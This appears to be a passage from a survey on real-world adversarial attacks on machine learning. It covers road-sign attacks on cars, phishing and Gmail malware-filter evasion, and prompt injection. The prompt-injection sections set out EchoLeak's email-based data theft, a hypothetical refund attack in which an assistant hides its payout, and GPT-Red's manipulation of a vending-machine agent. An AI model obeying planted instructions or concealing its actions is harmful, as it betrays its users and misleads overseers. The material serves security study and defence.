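How many inputs an attacker can try depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone who tries to pass a guarded gate by wearing glasses with a pattern that confuses face recognition risks arrest with each failure, so the average error rate is a useful measure of the gate's security. But someone uploading fake images through anonymous accounts can fail hundreds of times without penalty. The person at the gate could also buy the same system and practise at home, in which case a low average error rate helps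 much less.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users for *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Ivan Evtimov had also worked on the stop sign experiment. The researchers found that even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt, and they recommended that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the commonly studied attacks were not a significant concern for real deployments. In their experience, much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop.

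### Random lines across a handwritten digit

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker ignores ε. They used Madry and colleagues' classifier for MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The classifier was the leading defence of its kind in 2018. It was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts.

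The new rule was that a person must still be able to read the digit. The researchers left alone every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, and changed the rest freely. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They then drew a line across the picture at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data, and found an error after a median of six queries.

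Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, neither result refutes the defence, because its robustness claim doesn't cover changes above 0.3. The test was also hard for the classifier, which was trained on MNIST digits with plain backgrounds and had never had to ignore clutter. A model trained on photographs might do better. But users who relied on the digit classifier's robustness score would have had no warning of a weakness that anyone could find with a pen.

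### The defence of a toy problem

Goodfellow agreed that small changes are a poor model of real attacks. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture published a month before the joint paper, Goodfellow (2018) called them a "toy game" and "not a current, applied security problem". Goodfellow compared the game to Drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study for convenience, and recommended the game for basic research because its rules are clear and winning is hard.

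In this account, the purpose is to test a classifier on as many unfamiliar images as possible. People can't label them all, so researchers copy the label from the nearest image that already has one. They should therefore make ε as large as they can without changing what the picture shows, even if a person would notice the change.

This aim also explains why researchers often limit the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm) instead of using the L2 norm. In Goodfellow's MNIST example, the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart in L2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 moves it by 4.8, yet it is still clearly a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn the 4 into a 9, and the copied label would then be wrong. Measured by L∞, the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a limit of 0.3 keeps the label safe. (Goodfellow left out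 the 1s, many of which look like 7s.)

Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also work on images that nobody can label automatically. But by 2018 the best defences trained models directly for the game's score, and they failed outside its limits. The MNIST classifier, for example, withstood changes limited by L∞ but not changes limited by L1, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. Seven years later, Zimmerli and colleagues' experiment with coloured patterns showed that the problem persists.

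*Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on language models, argues that researchers still haven't solved even this toy problem and have since moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. This could be a reason to keep working on the toy problem, since a field that can't solve a problem with exact rules and automatic scoring is unlikely to do better without them. It could equally be a reason to try something else after so many years.

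Studying changes too small to see can be defended as basic research if the paper is about why neural networks make strange mistakes, but not if the paper uses a car crash as its motivation. Gilmer and colleagues asked authors to either present such work as a contribution to machine learning or study an attacker who could plausibly exist. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research may later matter for security.

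### Tests on commercial cars

Most research on altered road signs used the researchers' own models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from brands that sell well in the United States and tested whether stickers could hide a sign from them. They rebuilt three published attacks, prepared each on two publicly available detectors, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. For each combination, they drove past the altered sign three times on the roof of a car park.

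The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other two. The overall attack success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred from one model to another. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The sticker attack is a real threat to that car's owner, but an attacker who doesn't know which cars will pass would do far better to cover the sign with a bag.

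Wang and colleagues discovered that three of the four cars store a sign once they have detected it, along with its position. After showing a car a sign for one second, they took the sign away for a minute. The car still treated the sign as present until it had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works with probability p at each, independently, the chances are:

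- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall 35% of the time. A fake that works 20% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 89% of the time. Real video frames aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

But storing signs can't explain all the failures. The one car that didn't store them resisted every attack, and the car that fell for two of the attacks did store them. The attacks may have transferred badly to models that the attacks' designers had never seen, as Lu and colleagues' results would suggest.

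Fake signs have since worked much better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but are detected as road signs. They optimised the pictures on a public detector and tested them on two production cars whose models they had no access to. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each arrangement. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

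The researchers judged success from the dashboard, so the test doesn't show whether either car would have braked. In a separate simulation, a car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with their picture and in none with three older attacks, mainly because the detector recognised the new picture from much further away.

A detector's mistake often has no effect on how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) proposed testing attacks together with the software that tracks objects, plans a route and controls the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a finding that attacks which hide an object from the detector more than 70% of the time can still leave the car's driving unchanged. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians walking together carried patches that a car's model mistook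 for a stop sign. In several tests the model made this mistake often, but the car didn't stop. *AdROD* (2026), which tests a defence on a patched stop sign, cites earlier evidence that a car breaks a traffic rule only if detection fails over many frames.

Attackers can target distance estimation as well as sign recognition. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), plain black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Because the stripes are visible, a study limited to changes people can't see would not test them.

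These results mostly support Gilmer and colleagues, though the street-art pictures complicate their view that an attacker would choose something cruder. Anyone who wants cars to slow down could put up an ordinary speed limit sign, or wear one of the road-sign T-shirts that Gilmer and colleagues found on sale. But people would recognise such a sign as easily as the car would, whereas only 21% of the 121 people Ma and colleagues surveyed thought that their picture contained a real sign, against 90% for a genuine one. People rely heavily on the word "STOP", while detectors depend more on shape and colour, so the generator can leave the word out and still fool the car. An attacker using these pictures does gain from escaping notice, but the picture only has to pass as street art or an advertisement, and doesn't have to resemble an original. Even this worked only partly, since just 41% of the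 people surveyed thought they might come across such a picture in daily life.

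## Evidence from filters in commercial use

Data from phishing and malware filters are a better guide to what real attackers do than pictures stuck on road signs, because criminals try to get past these filters every day and few people have a reason to tamper with signs that way. Two studies of commercial filters seem to disagree. One found only crude tricks, while in the other, researchers used gradients to get a malicious file through Gmail.

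### Nine thousand doubtful web pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords or card details. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals attack machine learning phishing detectors the way researchers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector.

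*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes what is probably the same detector, since the two papers share three authors. The detector compares a page's appearance with the genuine websites of well-known brands and computes its confidence that the page imitates one of them. It treats the page as phishing if the confidence is high and as harmless if it is low. Pages in between go into a queue for staff to check, and users can still open them.

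In July 2022 about 9,000 phishing pages fell into this middle range, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest closely, and the website for *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The attackers had used simple, decades-old tricks, such as cropping, blurring or partly covering a logo, or writing the company's name in a different style. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

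This sample can't support the paper's title, mainly because it leaves out the most successful attacks, whatever method the attackers used. An attacker who could compute the detector's gradients would keep changing a page until the detector had little confidence that it was harmful. The detector would then pass the page as harmless, and the page would never join the queue that the sample came from.

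The sample is also small. Even if the 100 pages had been chosen at random from the 9,000, finding no gradient attacks among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, or 270 pages. Nobody can tell by looking at a distorted logo whether the attacker used an image editor or an optimisation program. Apruzzese and colleagues admit this on their conference poster, calling the task a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to give. They add that real attackers may compute gradients.

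The study shows that old tricks can get pages past a commercial deep-learning detector in large numbers, so criminals have little reason to try anything harder. In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when many common attacks already get through.

A phishing page also has to fool its visitor. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded the detector to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most of them, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised other pages. A badly blurred logo may therefore get past the detector but make the visitor suspicious. This gives the attacker a reason to limit the changes, but the page only has to look genuine to a visitor. Gilmer and colleagues would call such a page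 a non-suspicious input.

Attackers can learn little about many filters. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, has four layers, and only some of their components use machine learning. The early layers block attackers who send many attempts, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few attempts reach. The filter's response can be delayed, so a spammer may not know what triggered it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, since outsiders can't normally query them or see their weights. It repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and doesn't report a new search for evidence.

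### Thirteen bytes in an email attachment

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the claim about real attackers. Gmail can't run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment, because they are slow and expensive. It first looks for the signatures of known malware. File-type classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, then send each file to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it, so the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

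Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail had the same weights. Anyone could therefore get white-box access to one part of an otherwise closed system. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission, attacked it as follows:

1. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attacker finds bytes among these that can change without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive.
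2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for each of these bytes and picks the positions where a change would have the most effect.
3. The attacker tries new values at those positions, keeps the one that misleads Magika most, and repeats the process.

A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can't change it by a tiny amount, as the fast gradient sign method would. The attacker can only use the gradient to narrow down which changes to try.

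| Version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version, also used in Gmail | The weights, and freedom to break the file | 5 | 90% |
| Published version, also used in Gmail | The weights, but the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained from a different random start | One substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| With a secret key, as adopted | 512 substitute models | 50 | 20% |

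Altered malware only has to keep working, so the byte counts measure how hard the attack is, not how well the attacker hides it. Nasr and colleagues kept the counts because they allow comparisons between defences.

The success rates are for fooling Magika, not for getting malware into someone's inbox. The researchers describe the complete attack for only one file, a malicious PDF they chose because popular antivirus scanners missed it. They altered it to fool Magika and older file-type tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to their second account. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, but the simple rule about file names still made the attack harder, because on some other systems the attacker would have to persuade the recipient to restore the ending.

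Google's first option was to keep the production weights private. The attack then had to transfer from substitute models, as in the experiments on copying a model through its queries. With one substitute, the success rate fell to 35%, but attackers who trained more substitutes recovered much of that loss. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files too much, from 99% to 97% when training against changes of 10 bytes and to below 90% against changes of 15 bytes. Changes larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time.

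The defence Google adopted scrambles the file's bytes before the model reads them. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. In an ordinary AES round, changing one byte affects four bytes of its block in a way that depends on the key, so a change that misleads a substitute model with a different key will often fail on the real one. Accuracy fell sharply with more rounds, and full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

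Scrambling accounts for only part of the fall from 90% to 20%, because the attacker had the weights in the first test and only substitutes for them in the second. An attacker who stole the key and the new weights could still succeed, and so could one who queried the system a great many times. Even random changes fool the model if there are enough of them. But the key is a small secret that Google can replace, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep secrets of that kind.

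Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals seldom use gradients because something else is usually easier. They argue that gradients were the easier method in this case, since changing 13 bytes takes less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. That is open to dispute, as Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point to packers, ready-made programs that hide a file's contents, as an easier way past antivirus software. Nasr and colleagues also report no criminal who had used their method. Their finding that gradients could be used against a real product is compatible with Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that criminals succeeded against another filter without them. The main difference between the two filters is that anyone could download part of Gmail's.

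### What companies let outsiders do

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how common such access is, and reported the results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. About half of the respondents had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Their employers were in many fields, including healthcare, cybersecurity and carmaking, and 77% had headquarters in Europe or North America.

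The researchers compared the answers with the attacks described in earlier surveys of the research literature. The table shows how many queries an outsider could send to the respondents' models and how many the published attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allow it | Papers on black-box evasion | Papers on model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
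| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, which is true for more than half the respondents. But about as many companies set no query limit as allow fewer than 100 queries, and about 24% of respondents allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000.

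The survey found a similar gap between research and practice for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers that the researchers took from a literature survey, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Among the respondents, 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 7% said it was public. An attacker can also tamper with data at its source, so the researchers asked how much of the training data came from public sources. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and 20% used less than a tenth. The public share of a company's training data overstates what one attacker could alter, because no attacker controls all the public data that the company collects.

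This criticism doesn't apply to every poisoning attack. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, far less than 1% of the training text. A low share of public data also doesn't protect a company that starts from someone else's model, as 48% of respondents did.

Only 4.1% of the survey's respondents gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send it inputs, which a white-box attack needs. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require the weights. But if a company builds on a public model and keeps its own weights private, attackers can use the public model as a good substitute. The answers also cover only access that respondents knew about, so they leave out break-ins. The survey is from 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it may not represent today's language-model products well.

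*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller study of 12 professionals and 15 students. Five of the professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Eight had worked with neural networks, and when asked which attack was the most likely danger to such networks, five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. Apruzzese and colleagues mention a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which poisoning was also the main worry. Practitioners in both studies worried more about attacks on the training data than about the altered inputs that dominate research.

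Kakkad and colleagues also found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. These results come from 12 people and six statistical tests, so they are only weak evidence. Greater concern may not lead to tighter access, since Grosse and colleagues found no link between respondents' security knowledge and how open their systems were. The students tell us even less about academic opinion, because the study used them mainly to test two teaching exercises. After trying the exercises, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security.

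### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should rely on ordinary controls instead of paying for a robust model. A peer-reviewed version of their paper by Raff and colleagues appeared in 2025. They compare the expected cost of errors for a normal model with accuracy A and a robust model with accuracy A − z, where a share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The two models are equally good when

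c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

The left side of the equation assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the right side assumes that attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = pA. For a normal model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%.

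The formula overstates the benefit of robust models, since they make many more mistakes under attack than on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 figures given earlier allow a more realistic calculation. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary model on unaltered images, but it resists attack on 73.71% of images, while the ordinary model resists on none. If a successful attack and an ordinary error are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice once about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

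The answer therefore depends heavily on two numbers that most companies don't know. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of errors can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a borrower who received a loan by mistake may repay it, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. They also count the extra cost of training. If a robust model costs an extra $100,000 and is half a percentage point less accurate, with A and p as in their example, it prevents a net 4,500 errors over a million decisions. It then pays for itself only if each error costs more than about $22.

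Their alternative is to make attacks rarer or less useful. A company can require a credit card to query the model, add hand-written rules, and retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. To protect training data, it can attach a cryptographic signature to each example and its label, which reveals any later change to them. A signature doesn't help if the example was poisoned before the company collected it.

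Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A more robust face model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would have preferred that people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. The Gmail study also fits their argument fairly well, because the rule about file names hindered the attack and Google chose a secret key over adversarial training.

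This approach didn't work for one of the eight cases. Researchers took apart Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning, and found strings of text that made it treat malware as harmless when they were added to the file. Home users have the software on their own computers, so the company couldn't restrict who examined it. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable answers. They also advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to other companies to assess their need for robustness. They warn that as a company closes off easier routes of attack, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left.

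Some of Raff and colleagues' other judgements now look wrong. In 2023 they rated poisoning by outsiders unrealistic, although Bursztein had already reported large campaigns to mislabel spam in Gmail. They also doubted that anyone would steal a model through its query interface, because they thought building one would be easier. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have since described suggest that some companies disagree. Raff and colleagues set the attack rates in their comparison by judgement, so a company should replace them with its own measurements.

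### Attacks that nobody notices

All these estimates of how often attackers use subtle methods depend on someone noticing the attack, and crude attacks are easier to recognise and explain. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 successful attacks on filters use gradients and the rest are crude, and that defenders identify half of the crude attacks but only 1% of the gradient ones. They would then report 450 crude attacks and one gradient attack. Gradient attacks would make up about 0.2% of the known cases despite being a tenth of all successful attacks, and a researcher who read 100 reports would probably find none.

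Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The ratings were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers couldn't use them. The respondents may not have known the answer.

This doesn't mean hidden gradient attacks are common. Many successful attacks are discovered later because of the harm they do. A phishing victim loses money, or someone finds malware on an infected computer, regardless of the filter's confidence. An investigator may not learn how the attacker got past the filter, but can see that it failed. Attacks with no obvious victim, such as getting a pirated video past a copyright filter, are more likely to stay hidden.

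Competitions avoid part of the problem because the organisers record every submission. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. But the contestants couldn't see the detector's weights, so the contest is weak evidence about what a criminal would do with a published model like Magika. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so an attack that uses fewer queries may take the attacker more time.

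Biases in published research could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable commercial systems are, even if many real attacks go unreported. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among the works that 16 reviews cited. Zhang argues that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, while companies seldom publish the defences they use.

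Random audits would give better evidence than either incident reports or research papers. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly have people check a random sample of a model's decisions. For a phishing detector, the sample would have to include pages that the detector had confidently passed as harmless. The July 2022 data left these out. Checkers should look at the web address as well as the page, since a good imitation can fool experts. If they examined 3,000 confidently passed pages and found no phishing, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such pages were phishing. At a service that passes ten million pages a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 missed phishing pages daily.

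## Instructions hidden in what an AI assistant reads

A phishing email has to get past a filter and then deceive the person who opens it. If that person has an AI assistant read the mail, the attacker can write for the assistant instead. Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, email or file that the assistant reads while working for someone else.

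### From planted text to a harmful action

Suppose the marketplace gives its support staff an assistant that can read sellers' messages, look up accounts and issue refunds. An attack could go like this:

1. A seller sends a complaint with an extra paragraph, worded like a company rule, that calls for a refund to a certain account.
2. A staff member asks the assistant to summarise the day's complaints. Software fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input, after the company's standing instructions and the staff member's request.
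3. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and produces a tool call, a request for the refund program to pay.
4. The refund program pays, because the assistant has permission to issue refunds.
5. The model writes the summary and leaves out the refund.

The seller never breaks into the company's systems. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a security assistant that reads planted text and downgrades a serious alert. They argue that a test that looks only for stolen passwords and compromised servers would miss this failure.

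The attack depends on the third step. A language model chooses each token t_k using the probabilities

q(t_k | s, u, d, t₁ … t_(k−1))

where s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's request and d is the material the assistant has fetched. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give s and u priority. But the marks are just more input, and nothing in the formula stops a sentence in d from influencing the answer as a command would.

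Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could become part of a database command. Programmers solved it by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that better detection of malicious text didn't solve it. Setting the structure first works because database commands have a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

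### EchoLeak, an attack by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats and gives the relevant passages to a language model. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found a way to steal that material with one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

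The attacker needed only the victim's email address and could write from any account, but the email had to get through several protections. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed it because the instructions seemed meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The researchers made the email long, with sections on many common office topics, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into the web address of an image, which the victim's browser would then try to load. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter didn't recognise one way of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. The instructions also said never to refer to the email, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

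The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web security measures. If either had worked, it would have stopped this version of the attack, even though the model had already followed the planted instructions.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but the victim does have to use Copilot in a way that retrieves the email. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that in the demonstration, the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email. The data at risk were whatever was in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and any files or messages it had fetched. These could be very sensitive, but they weren't everything the company had stored.

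Microsoft was slow to repair the flaw. It tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft completed the patch that month. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs the service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

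Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected. It can search its own logs, which outsiders can't, but neither Goldman nor SC Media explains how Microsoft checked. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack could work on a major product, but not that criminals were using one.

Researchers have reported similar flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack, fixed in July 2024, in which the victim still had to click a link. In 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, which used visually hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a Gmail inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the attack on its own network. Microsoft has since recorded another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let outsiders obtain information. Microsoft classes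 it as command injection, which may or may not mean planted text of this kind, and says it has fully mitigated the flaw.

### No original to stay close to

A small-perturbation attack must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is an input that the model handles correctly, x′ is the attacker's altered version, and ε limits the distance D between them. The EchoLeak email that Copilot read had no original x, because the attacker wrote it from scratch. A short instruction can do more harm than a long one, so even if we treated the mailbox without the email as x, the number of added words would be a poor measure of the danger.

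The limit ε is also meant to keep a change from being noticed, but planted text can be in plain view. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, an email of this kind needs at most to be non-suspicious, and often nobody looks at it before the assistant does. The attacker gains more by hiding what the assistant has done than by hiding the text. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues therefore generally counted an attack as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one of their scenarios, the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and omits it from a summary that otherwise looks normal.

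Both kinds of attack can reach a robot through its camera. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish a robot that misreads altered pixels from one that reads a sign correctly and then wrongly obeys it. Adversarial training against small pixel changes addresses the first failure but doesn't obviously help with the second, because the robot's vision is working properly.

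How much harm an attack does depends mostly on the assistant's tools. In a blog post, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these can't leak private data to an attacker, however easily planted text misleads it, but it may still do other damage, such as issuing a refund. Robust accuracy counts every error equally, so it doesn't distinguish a misled assistant that writes a bad summary from one that empties an account. If the assistant has a memory, the planted text can also affect later conversations.

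### What GPT-Red may change and see

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it trained to write prompt injections and keeps for internal use. Unlike the paper by Harshith and colleagues, the paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the attacker is allowed to do before reporting the attacker's main results.

GPT-Red learned by playing against other models. In each round, the training software chose a task for the defending model, such as searching the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining a private key. GPT-Red wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, revised it and submitted a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack was valid and succeeded, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. GPT-Red faced many different defenders because in early trials with only one, it settled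 on a narrow set of tricks.

The threat model limits what GPT-Red can change, how often it can try and what it can see. The table compares these limits with the position of a real outsider.

| Condition for GPT-Red | How well it matches a real attacker |
|---|---|
| Changes one tool response or a set of non-privileged files | Fits a single email or web page, but a real attacker can plant text in many places |
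| Can't change privileged files, such as a user's AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for a coding assistant | Usually fits, but not if the attacker has broken into the account or the user downloads a project that includes such a file |
| Has a limited number of queries to the target model | Too strict for a product that anyone can buy and practise on, and too generous for a company's private assistant |
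| Typically sees the latest user request and the original content | Usually too generous, since the sender of an email rarely knows what the recipient will ask |
| Sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities of its tokens | Too generous for a closed service, but realistic for a model with public weights |
| Its text goes where the defender will read it | Too generous, since EchoLeak's email first had to be retrieved |

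Where GPT-Red's knowledge differs from a real attacker's, GPT-Red usually has the advantage. This is a strength in a test of a defence, according to the worst-case rule of Carlini and colleagues. But GPT-Red is mostly more limited in what it can change. A real attacker could plant consistent false statements on five websites, or steal a password and edit the standing instructions, and GPT-Red could do neither. The results are therefore neither a worst case nor an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

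The limits on what GPT-Red can change are still reasonable. Without them, GPT-Red could earn rewards in training by rewriting parts of the task that no outsider controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that can't happen. An attacker who can edit a user's privileged files has also already got past another protection, and ordinary access control should secure those files.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the GPT-Red model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios were copied from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and differed from those used in training. Part of GPT-Red's lead came from being able to query the target repeatedly. GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better once it could query the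 target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

They also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took messages from customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The price change worked because GPT-Red's message contained false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. Few outsiders could arrange a simulation that matched the real agent so closely. But the attack also exploited a fault that has little to do with language models, since software can check who sent a message without using the model.

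### Training models to resist

Many early defences did very well in tests until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The simplest defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test for assistants with tools, succeeded against two such defences as little as 1% of the time. A program that used the results to revise its attacks succeeded against the same defences more than 95% of the time.

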